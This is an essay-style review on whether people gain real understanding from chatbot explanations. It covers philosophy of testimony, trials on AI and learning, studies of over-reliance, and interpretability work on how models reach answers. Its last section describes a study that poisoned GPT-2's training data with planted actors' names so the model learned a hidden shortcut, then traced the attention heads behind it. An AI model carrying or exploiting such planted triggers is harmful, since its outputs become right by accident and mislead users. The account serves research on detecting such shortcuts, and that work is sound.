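The toaster and printer questions are the most informative, because the user can't answer them by remembering the chatbot's answer. They also test different abilities, since someone may be able to add up the currents when asked but not think of an overload when a breaker trips at work.

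A seventh question would help, because a user can learn a stock reply just as a model can. Suppose a reading lamp trips its breaker every time it is switched on, with nothing else on the circuit. The lamp draws less than an amp, so the likely cause is a fault. A user who answers "overload" probably isn't comparing currents.

Some people could pass most of these tests without accepting the explanation. Malfatti (2019) points out in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* that we can understand Ptolemy's theory of the planets while knowing that it is false. Likewise, a user still convinced that the dryer's cord is damaged could work out what an overload would do. The judge should therefore also ask what the user thinks tripped *this* breaker.

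A good score doesn't show that the explanation is correct, either. If the chatbot had wrongly blamed the cord, a bright user could still have explained in their own words how a damaged cord trips a breaker and recognised the same fault in a toaster. The questions test whether the user grasps the explanation, so the judge still has to check the explanation and its source separately.

### Is grasp an ability or a picture of what depends on what?

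Hills treats grasp as a set of abilities. Grimm (2006) similarly holds that someone who grasps a system can anticipate how a change in one part would affect the others. Other philosophers put more weight on knowing how one thing depends on another. Kvanvig holds that grasp concerns the relationships between pieces of information. Boyd, in *Environmental Luck and the Structure of Understanding*, separates the process of grasping from the mental picture it produces.

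Having such a picture isn't enough, because a person can connect things for very bad reasons. Boyd imagines a horoscope reader who believes that Saturn's distance from the sun calms their fiery Scorpio temperament, and that this helps them make level-headed financial decisions. The picture is connected, but the reader doesn't grasp anything, because they formed the picture badly and can't give good explanations of related events.

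Hazlett agrees that understanding requires abilities but thinks they are its consequences, not parts of it. You can explain climate change, and predict what a new policy would do to it, *because* you understand why it is happening. People often come to understand something by trying to explain it, which might seem to conflict with this view. Hazlett replies with the example of a guest who gropes for the light switch in a dark hotel room. The guest learns where the switch is by finding it, and that knowledge enables the guest to find it from then on. Similarly, a first attempt at an explanation can produce understanding, which then gives the person a lasting ability to explain.

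If the abilities being tested are part of understanding, a user who lacks them doesn't fully understand. If they are consequences of understanding, a failed test is only evidence that the user doesn't understand, and it may have another cause. A user might see that the currents add up but make an arithmetic mistake or struggle to put it into words. Hazlett gives examples of knowledge that is hard to express verbally, such as knowing what a house wren looks like.

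If a user struggles with the second question, the judge should therefore let them draw the circuit instead. Hills could accept this advice too, since people sometimes fail to use an ability they have. The two accounts differ less in practice than in theory if the judge gives the user more than one way to answer.

### Can telling someone give them understanding?

Hazlett calls philosophers "pessimists" if they deny that testimony can transmit understanding in the way it transmits knowledge, and "optimists" if they think it can. Zagzebski, a pessimist, holds that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding, and that the learner has to do the thinking. Hills says more cautiously that testimony isn't usually a good way to gain understanding. She thinks the abilities in her list come from practice, like riding a bike, which hardly anyone learns from a textbook.

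The optimists include Sliwa, Boyd and Grimm. Boyd's main example in *Testifying Understanding* is from baseball. A pitcher deliberately throws four bad pitches, which lets the batter walk to first base. A puzzled spectator who knows the game asks why, and a friend replies that this batter is very good and the next one is weak. The spectator seems to understand at once. Boyd says the new information "slots in" to connections the spectator already grasps.

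How easily this happens depends on the person. Boyd thinks an experienced boxer may understand how to fight a left-hander just from being told that it is like fighting a right-hander, except that you have to counter the left hand instead of the right. A beginner, in Boyd's view, would also have to practise. Boyd calls understanding "easy" if almost anyone has the background for it, and adds that an expert can find something easy that is very hard for everyone else.

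Hazlett also questions whether abilities always need practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done a steak is by comparing it with the muscle below the thumb. When the thumb and index finger touch, the muscle feels like rare meat, and with each extra finger that touches the thumb, it feels like a more cooked steak. Someone who has just heard this can test a steak correctly the first time. Similarly, a user who can already add and compare numbers may be able to answer the fourth and sixth questions about the breaker without practice.

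Pessimists can reply that anything so easy isn't understanding. Pritchard holds that understanding is a strong achievement, which involves overcoming a significant obstacle or using a significant ability. Boyd answers with Pritchard's own example of Tiger Woods, who sinks a long putt easily but still achieves something because he uses a skill that took years to develop. An expert who takes in a new explanation without effort is also using such a skill. This argument works better for the boxer than for the ordinary breaker user, who has no special skill. Hazlett's reply covers both by denying that understanding is always an achievement. If you come home to a shredded pillow and find the dog chewing a piece of it, you immediately understand why the pillow is in shreds.

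Grimm argues that hearers have to assemble knowledge as well as understanding. This challenges the pessimists' view that testimony delivers knowledge whole but understanding in parts, as if you asked for a corkscrew and someone handed you a bag of corkscrew parts. If a linguist tells you that phonemes can take variant allophones, you learn nothing unless you know what those words mean. Whether the aim is knowledge or understanding, telling works easily for a hearer who is "primed" and may not work at all for one who isn't.

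The two sides are fairly close, and their remaining dispute is largely about what counts as transmission. Zagzebski allows that some understanding is easy, such as understanding a stop sign, but denies that even this passes from one person to another. Boyd and Grimm accept that hearers must make the connections themselves, but add that a prepared hearer does so while following the sentence. Gilbertson (2020), in *Understanding by Testimony*, observes that Malfatti defends a liberal conception of transmission without arguing directly that understanding can be transmitted. Malfatti and Findl, in *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, do argue that it can, though under conditions that differ significantly from those for knowledge.

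Both sides make much the same prediction about the breaker user, that whether the word "overload" is enough depends on what the user already knows about circuits.

### What the hearer needs

The table compares the conditions that the main positions set.

| | Background knowledge | What the hearer must do | Fit between explanation and hearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagzebski and Hills | Lays the groundwork, but isn't enough | Make the connections, which for Hills takes practice | A good teacher can create the right conditions |
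| Boyd | Enough to make the explanation easy for this hearer | Interpret the words and treat the speaker as trustworthy | The new information slots into connections the hearer already grasps |
| Grimm | Enough to prime the hearer | Piece the connections together | Speakers usually adjust what they say to their audience |
| Malfatti | The hearer's existing beliefs about the subject | Add, drop or connect beliefs | The new information must make sense in light of those beliefs |

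Boyd also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the speaker understands what they are explaining. A chatbot might not meet this condition, but Boyd doesn't insist on it. If Lackey is right that people learn from a speaker's words rather than the speaker's state of mind, Boyd sees no reason why they couldn't also gain understanding from those words.

Malfatti's condition is the most useful for finding out what has gone wrong. Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, sets abilities aside and explains understanding as fit with what a person already believes. A fact can fail to fit in three ways, and each has its own remedy:

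- **The person couldn't have expected it.** A user who has never heard that currents add up will be surprised that two working appliances can trip a breaker together. The remedy is to supply the missing fact.
- **It conflicts with something they believe.** A user may think that breakers trip only when something is broken. They have to give up that belief before the explanation can make sense.
- **It isn't connected to anything.** A user may remember the word "overload" but draw no conclusions from it. They need to see how it relates to the numbers on the labels.

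A chatbot that responds to all three users by repeating the explanation in simpler words will probably help only some of them.

Fit isn't enough for understanding, because a false explanation can fit too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a self-proclaimed psychic who sees someone trip and believes he caused the fall. His friends and family humour him, so the explanation agrees with everything he thinks he knows, but he doesn't understand why the person fell. The encyclopedia uses the example against a different account of understanding, by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, but it also applies here. Malfatti anticipates the objection that the model is too subjective and proposes to strengthen the model.

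### The flamingos at Lake Constance

An explainer needs epistemic empathy to find out which of these problems a hearer has. Malfatti, in the 2025 paper on ChatGPT, uses this term for the ability to see how the world looks given another person's beliefs, without having to share them.

Malfatti gives the example of an imaginary school trip. A student sees flamingos at Lake Constance and asks whether they have escaped from a nearby zoo. The teacher realises that the student thinks the lake is too cold for wild flamingos. The teacher replies that there is no zoo nearby and that winters at the lake have become much milder, pointing out that it is mid-November and everyone is wearing shirts. The teacher adds that the birds may have left a habitat that was becoming too hot and dry, and reminds the student of the green parrots they noticed in the schoolyard the week before. The student can now connect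 the flamingos, the parrots and the warm weather with climate change.

Malfatti was impressed that ChatGPT 4.0 offered any explanations for a similar sighting, since the only question in the message was "Weird, right?".

The imaginary teacher has some advantages over the chatbot. The student's suggested explanation reveals what the student assumes, and the teacher knows what the class saw last week and that there is no zoo nearby. Malfatti notes that ChatGPT fits its replies to types of average user, not to individuals, and expects a version with details of each person's education and reading to do much better. A chatbot can also ask the breaker user, "Did you know that the currents of two appliances add up?", and the answer would reveal a good deal about that user.

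Malfatti then asked how to explain the flamingos to a four-year-old. ChatGPT's suggested speech compared them to travellers who might have stopped at the lake for a rest. Malfatti takes this as a sign that the system can adapt to what a small child knows. But the speech mentions only the journey and leaves out the possibilities that the birds escaped or were released, which nothing in the conversation had ruled out. The child could understand the whole speech and still end up with the wrong cause.

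Some simplification is harmless. If a five-year-old believes that gravity makes a ball fall, Malfatti thinks it would be no kindness to correct her by telling her about the curvature of spacetime. Her explanation still helps her make sense of falling objects, whereas the story about travellers would only mislead if the flamingos came from a zoo.

### Does the chatbot have to care?

Malfatti's other requirement for a good teacher is epistemic care, which means valuing another person's epistemic well-being and acting to promote it. This sometimes requires more than giving people what they ask for. In Malfatti's example, a student memorises isolated facts to win pub trivia nights. A caring teacher might set an exam that nobody can pass without understanding the subject.

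A user with a tripping breaker who writes "just tell me what to unplug" also has a narrow aim. A chatbot that behaved like a caring teacher would answer the question, then add that the appliances' currents add up and the total must stay below the breaker's limit. The extra sentence would help the user when they buy a new appliance.

Malfatti finds caring behaviour in ChatGPT's replies about the flat Earth, but denies that the system cares. Real care requires the right motive, and Malfatti thinks an algorithm for predicting responses can't have one. The motive matters partly because it makes good behaviour more stable. But one can test the stability of a chatbot's behaviour directly by rewording the question. If its explanations remain correct and well suited to the user, the user can learn from them whether or not the system cares.

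Malfatti's trial shows that a chatbot could already, at least sometimes, reply as an attentive teacher would. It can't show how often, because Malfatti wrote only a few prompts and judged the replies by criteria from the same paper. The trial used ChatGPT 4.0, which is far behind the models people use now. Its successes make similar behaviour likely in newer models, but developers may have trained those models to reply quite differently, and its weaknesses are little evidence of theirs. Malfatti accepts that only a comparison of several models could confirm that the findings apply more widely.

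The trial also didn't test any readers, though Malfatti predicts that a reader of average education would very probably gain some understanding from the flamingo reply. One could ask readers, for example, what they would expect to notice about the birds if the birds had escaped from a zoo. A reader who understood the three explanations might suggest that the birds would be unusually tame, while one who had only memorised them might have no idea.

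## Measuring understanding in people who use AI

Trust and satisfaction are poor measures of understanding. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had people rate how well an AI's response justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. When the response included an explanation but no links to sources, the average rating was 5.52 for correct answers and 5.51 for incorrect ones. To find out whether people understand an explanation, researchers have to give them a task that requires using it.

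### Four tests and how they mislead

The table shows four ways to test understanding in the user whose 12.5-amp heater and 10-amp dryer trip a 15-amp breaker. Factors other than understanding can raise or lower the score on any of these tests.

| Test | Example | Other reasons for a high score | Other reasons for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided transfer question | Can a 9-amp vacuum cleaner run with the heater? (No, the total is 21.5 amps.) | The user knew this already, or looked it up | The user didn't try |
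| What-if question | Would a 20-amp breaker have stopped the trips? (No, 22.5 is still too much.) | A lucky guess between yes and no | A slip in the arithmetic |
| Spotting a wrong explanation | A friend says the dryer alone draws too much for the breaker. Is that right? (No, it draws 10 amps.) | The user rejects everything | The user defers to a confident friend |
| Delayed retest | Similar questions a week later | The user read more in the meantime | The user understood at the time but has forgotten |

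A test before the explanation shows what the user already knew, and a comparison group shows what people learn without AI. Supervising the tests is just as important. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares students' results on an online mathematics platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, students did worse on word problems in supervised tests but appeared to do better in unsupervised ones. Other things also changed in those years, so the comparison can't prove that AI caused the decline. But judging by the unsupervised scores alone, students would have seemed to be learning more.

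The test also needs new material. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people worked out the root cause of a problem, with or without an AI assistant, and then answered questions about the same task unaided. Those who had used AI did no worse, and those among them with less education did modestly better. The paper describes these gains as carrying over rather than as "learning", because participants answered immediately and never faced a new problem. A breaker user who remembers the word "overload" could do well on such a test.

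### Trials that take the AI away

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4, and others used a version prompted to give hints instead of solutions. Grades on the practice problems rose by 48% with the plain version and by 127% with the hints. When the students lost access, those who had used the plain version got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The hints largely prevented this harm.

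*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in adults. Its three randomised trials, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, had 1,222 participants in total. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solution to each problem. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these in the first trial, against 74% for the group without AI. The figures were 71% and 77% in the second trial, and 76% and 89% in the reading trial.

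The gap in the first trial is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but participants with AI could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second trial fixed this by testing participants without AI at the start, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

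Some of the remaining gap may reflect effort. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and the AI group skipped more often in all three trials, although the difference in the second trial could be due to chance. If the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped, skipping would account for about half of the gap in each trial, and the rest must come from wrong answers.

In the second trial, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. This suggests that asking for answers caused the harm, but participants chose how to use the AI. Those who chose not to use it at all solved 89%, well above the comparison group, even though all the groups had scored about the same on the first test. That is hard to explain unless they were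 more motivated or more able in a way that test didn't measure.

Another 2026 trial, reported in Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI raised test scores. The 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. All could use the web, and half could also use AI, mostly through a ChatGPT account that the researchers provided. On a supervised test straight afterwards, the group without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely students' scores vary). The test had five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question on average.

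A week later the AI group was still ahead, by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), though a difference of that size could be due to chance. The AI group's unaided essays also got somewhat higher marks. Some students broke the rules during the first test, more of them in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for 17% to 22% of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller gain measured then is more trustworthy.

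The two trials differ in what the AI replaced. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem misses the practice the comparison group gets. Contractor and Reyes's students had new material to learn in a fixed time, and they most often used AI to explain concepts. Students who used it only to write for them handed in much better essays at first, but had no advantage in the unaided essay a week later. They made up 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people. In the breaker example, a user who asks why the power goes off is more like the students who asked for explanations, while one who asks only what to unplug is more like the people who copied answers.

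Fan (2026, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*) reviews these and other trials and finds results ranging from clear harm to clear benefit. In one, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. In another, with 120 participants, chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had studied in the usual way. Fan thinks the results most likely vary because people did different amounts of the thinking themselves. However, no trial has directly assigned how much of the thinking people do. Researchers can assign a chatbot that gives hints, but a student may still read the hints passively.

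Two trials from September 2026 look more favourable to AI tutors, but neither shows much about whether students gained understanding. *StudentBench* (2026) finds that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on questions from the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. It tested people only immediately after tutoring and had no group that practised alone, so practice may explain much of both gains. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compares an AI tutor with ordinary revision for British school science exams. The tutored students scored 13.95 marks on average and the others 11.39. But only 644 of the 929 students took the final test, and the dropout rate was higher in the ordinary revision group (33.2%) than in the tutored group (27.7%). The true gain from tutoring is probably larger than the measured gap if the dropouts were mainly weaker students, and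 smaller if they were mainly stronger ones.

The effect remains uncertain even when trials are pooled. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines 12 studies of learning aids based on language models, with 955 students. The average gain in knowledge was 0.53 standard deviations, but the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a large loss (−0.81) to a very large gain (1.88).

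### Learning from a chatbot or from a web search

The largest comparison of chatbots with web search found that people who learned about a topic from a language model's summary tended to develop shallower knowledge than people who used a standard search, even when the core facts were the same. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). The proposed reason for the difference is that people who search have to find and combine the information themselves.

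Melumad and Yun also had participants write advice based on what they had learned. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 other people, who didn't know where the advice came from, found it less helpful and informative when the writer had used a language model. Advice is an indirect measure of understanding, since someone can understand a topic and still write little about it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay didn't depend on how good their advice was.

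Smaller studies lean the same way or find no difference. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people who used ChatGPT scored lower on a knowledge test than people who used Google, but the overall difference could be due to chance. The Google group did significantly better on two questions about applying or evaluating what they had learned, including a what-if kind of task that involved interpreting a nutrition label. Those two results are suggestive, but when researchers test many questions one by one, a few differences will turn up by chance. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) had 20 students learn how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. The exchanges with ChatGPT seemed richer, but the students learned no more from them. With so few students, only a very large difference would have been noticeable.

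Melumad and Yun had people use a language model instead of searching, while Contractor and Reyes's students could use AI as well as the web, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Students with AI spent a slightly larger share of their time reading and searching, and a smaller share writing, than students without it. So a chatbot may help people who use it to understand what they are reading but hinder those who use it to avoid reading.

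### Accepting right and wrong explanations

Researchers who study reliance on AI ask whether people accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers also varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

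| The AI's answer | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Incorrect | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with incorrect ones, although participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Explanations also made people less curious. Among those shown a correct answer without sources, 71.4% wanted to ask a follow-up question when there was no explanation, compared with 28.2% when there was one.

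When answers came without explanations, participants agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One began with the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of them in Brazil. People relied less on explanations like this, so some participants were reading critically.

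Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used harder questions, from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't check the answer. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, of which four were right and four wrong. There were five groups of 25 people:

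- One group saw only the answer.
- Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model produces before it answers.
- A third saw a summary of that trace.
- A fourth saw an explanation that argued for the answer.
- The last saw arguments for and against it.

The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. With arguments on both sides, people accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones.

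Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only the two-sided version really helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the reasoning trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides, and people did better with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone (53.8%). Each acceptance rate also comes from only about 100 judgements, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgements.

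The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest among people who saw only the answer (47.3%) and slightly lower among those who saw a one-sided explanation (43.9%). This measure depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the one-sided group, but the AI was right 95% of the time. For every 100 answers, they would accept about 70 right ones and 3 wrong ones, so false trust would fall to about 4% even though they were no better at judging answers. Reporting the two acceptance rates separately is a better measure of users' judgment.

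Before each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer, might solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table shows how often each group then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| Familiarity | Answer alone | Argument for | For and against | Reasoning trace | Summary of trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.5% | 63.6% | 79.2% |
| Might solve it | 47.4% | 61.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 51.8% |
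| Couldn't solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best without any explanation. Reading arguments on both sides may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgement, but few participants knew the answers to such hard problems, so the percentages for this group are especially uncertain. People who weren't sure did better with any explanation than with none, and those who thought they might have solved the problem did best with the two-sided one. The same explanation may therefore help one user catch an error and distract another.

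Neither experiment tests grasp directly. Kim and colleagues asked about facts, and a person can reject a false claim about Brazil without being able to explain why it is false. In both experiments, the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than a current model is on ordinary questions. People who rarely see errors may be less alert to them.

### Do people overrate what they understand?

People overrate their understanding even without AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people think they know how a zipper or a bicycle works, but their confidence drops sharply when they are asked to explain it in detail. A fluent AI explanation could make this worse because, as *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues, it is hard to tell understanding an explanation from merely reading a smooth one.

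*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports a test for this effect in 85 students and recent graduates. Each participant used one of four chatbots to learn a concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle. Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but averaged 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded their explanations. They also had the lowest average on the puzzle, 1.40 out of 4. Users of a chatbot that gave guided hints scored about 45% higher on the puzzle.

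The puzzle result is fairly strong, but the evidence of overconfidence is weaker. The self-rating of 4.65 out of 5 and the grade of 1.90 out of 3 are on different scales, so the size of the mismatch is unclear. The differences between the four groups' grades on the concept could also be due to chance. There was no group without AI, so these people might have overrated themselves just as much after reading a textbook.

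Other trials compare AI users with non-users, with mixed results. In a pilot trial, *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, students rated their understanding at 4.3 out of 5 after preparing with a chatbot and 3.9 after preparing in the usual way. On a later test they averaged 1.7 and 1.5 out of 2, a difference that could be due to chance. But their teachers gave them clearly higher marks for group discussions after they had used the chatbot, so some of the extra confidence may have been deserved. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found that students learned more with AI but rated their own knowledge no higher than the other students did.

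We therefore can't safely assume that AI users always overestimate their understanding. But how helpful an explanation feels is a poor guide to whether it is right. In Palod and colleagues' study, when people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful.

### Why a test of grasp can't detect luck

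Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, have identical heaters, dryers and breakers, and know equally little about electricity. Each asks a chatbot why the power goes off and gets the same answer, word for word, that the heater and dryer together draw more current than the breaker allows. Ana's chatbot calculated this from the wattages, while Ben's only attached the fixed warning about space heaters. Both users believe the answer without checking it.

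Ana and Ben should get the same score on any test of grasp. A person's score depends on what they know, what they can do and how hard they try, and Ana and Ben are alike in all three. They differ only in how the two chatbots produced the words, and nothing in either user's mind reflects that. If Ana can say what a 20-amp breaker would do, so can Ben. Asking more questions or testing them again in a week would measure their grasp more precisely but wouldn't tell them apart.

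If Ben asked a follow-up question, his chatbot might repeat the warning, while Ana's would give a useful answer. They would then have read different words, and a test would show the difference in what they had learned. It still wouldn't show that Ben's first explanation was right by accident.

Showing both users a wrong explanation comes closer to measuring luck, because it indicates what they would have done if their chatbots had been wrong. Whether a belief could easily have been false depends partly on the source and partly on the user. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer to one in ten sensible wordings of a question, a user who believes everything would end up with a false belief 10% of the time, and a user who catches half of the errors would end up with one 5% of the time. Researchers can estimate the share of errors a user catches by testing the user, but they have to test the chatbot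 to learn how often it errs.

How much this matters depends on whether people can gain understanding from a source that is right by accident. Kvanvig holds that they can, and if so, the tests have missed nothing. If Pritchard is right that they can't, Ben doesn't understand, and no test score he gets could show that.

### A proposed experiment on reliability and correctness

Experiments can still show how people respond to an unreliable source. None of the researchers above has carried out the design proposed below. Kim and colleagues came closest, but their participants all used the same AI, which was right half the time, and they never learned whether its answers were correct.

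Participants would first ask a chatbot 20 practice questions about household faults and see the right answer after each. The chatbot would be right 19 times for half of the participants and 10 times for the other half. Everyone would then ask why a breaker trips. Half of each group would get a correct explanation and half an incorrect one, and the wording of each explanation would be the same for both groups.

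| | Correct explanation: overload | Incorrect explanation: damaged cord |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable source (19 of 20)** | Do people accept it without checking? | Does a good record make people miss a rare error? |
| **Unreliable source (10 of 20)** | Do people reject it, or check it first? | Does a poor record help people catch the error? |

Researchers would record whether participants accept the explanation and whether they check it, for example by spending half a minute running the dryer alone in a simulation. Participants would then take a supervised test with new appliances. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70% to 60% between two conditions, researchers would need about 350 people in each, far more than the 25 per group in Palod and colleagues' study.

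The results could show whether people adjust their trust to a source's record or respond mainly to how convincing the explanation sounds. They might also show that people learn more from a correct explanation when its source is unreliable, if distrust leads them to test the dryer for themselves.

The design needs the practice questions because, without them, participants who got the correct explanation would see the same thing from either chatbot, as Ana and Ben did, and their scores could differ only by chance.

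## Checking how the model reached its answer

Testing Ana and Ben cannot show that Ben's chatbot merely attached a stock warning, but inspecting the chatbot might. If the chatbot's developers wrote a rule that adds the warning, anyone with access to the software can find it. But a language model can also learn to add the warning during training, in which case no line of code contains the rule. Detecting this may take interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model.

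Asking the model again with a different wattage for the dryer can expose the habit. Interpretability methods, which examine the model's internals, can add evidence about what produced the original answer and reveal habits that nobody thought to test for.

### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates. In each layer, parts called attention heads carry information from one token to another, and parts called multilayer perceptrons process the information at each token. The last token's updated list determines how likely each possible next token is.

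A feature is a pattern in these numbers that stands for something. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. It became active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or an image showed it. This activity alone didn't prove that the feature affected the model's answers, so Templeton's team fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When they then asked the model about its physical form, its reply began, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

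A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They did this by drawing attribution graphs, which are approximate maps of the features that activated one another on the way from a prompt to an answer. The method has four steps:

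1. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a more readable replacement for the multilayer perceptrons, with 30 million features of which only a few are active at once.
2. They run a prompt through the replacement and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
3. They remove whatever contributed little and group the remaining features by meaning, which they judge by hand.
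4. They return to the original model, suppress one group of features, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, and the original model may work differently.

In a simple example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for state capitals to produce the answer. A more direct link also ran from Dallas to Austin. But when the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento", so the answer did depend on the state.

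### The preeclampsia diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a medical case. A 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name another symptom the doctor should ask about. It answered visual disturbances, and its second choice was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that does not appear in the prompt.

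The graph showed that the model reached this answer through a diagnosis, not merely because medical texts often mention such words together. The patient's details activated features for preeclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure next. The preeclampsia features then activated features for its other symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, were also active.

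When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. Those features had therefore helped cause the original answer.

This is good evidence that the answer wasn't right by accident, but suppressing a feature doesn't show how the model would respond to a different patient. Because pregnancy contributed so much, the same features might become active too readily for any pregnant woman with abdominal pain. To find out, researchers would have to change the patient's blood pressure and liver results in the prompt and see whether the diagnosis changed.

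Lindsey and colleagues give three more medical examples. In two of them, the graph again ran through a plausible disease. In the last, a man had worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. This is an excellent question because it helps distinguish heart failure from an acute coronary syndrome, in which too little blood suddenly reaches the heart. But the features for that syndrome received only weak input from the man's symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two conditions. A doctor could approve of this answer even though nobody knows whether the model reached it by sound reasoning.

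### The film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) created a model that often gave right answers for a bad reason. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted actors' names in about 0.3% of the training reviews, so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 new reviews, running each one with its original actor's name and again with each planted name in its place.

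| Review | Original name | Planted name that fits the review | Planted name that conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% correct | 96.8% correct | 54.3% correct |
| Negative | 69.9% correct | 87.4% correct | 33.4% correct |

On average, the model was right about 92.1% of the reviews when the name fitted and 43.9% of the same reviews when it conflicted. So for at least 48.2% of the reviews, the model was right only when the name fitted. That is more than half of its correct answers with fitting names. Those answers were right by accident, since the researchers had inserted the names, which had nothing to do with the reviewers' opinions.

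To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues went through the model one part at a time, replacing the activity produced by a planted name with the activity produced by a random name. A few attention heads in the later layers responded to the planted name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. The researchers then copied this circuit's activity from a review with the "negative" actor into the same review with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 percentage points, compared with 19.5 when the actor's name was present, so the circuit explains a little over half of the effect.

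Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, cite this as a case of successful performance that relies on a shortcut. That is true of many reviews with a planted name, but the model was also right on 77% of reviews with their original names, which the planted shortcut can't explain.

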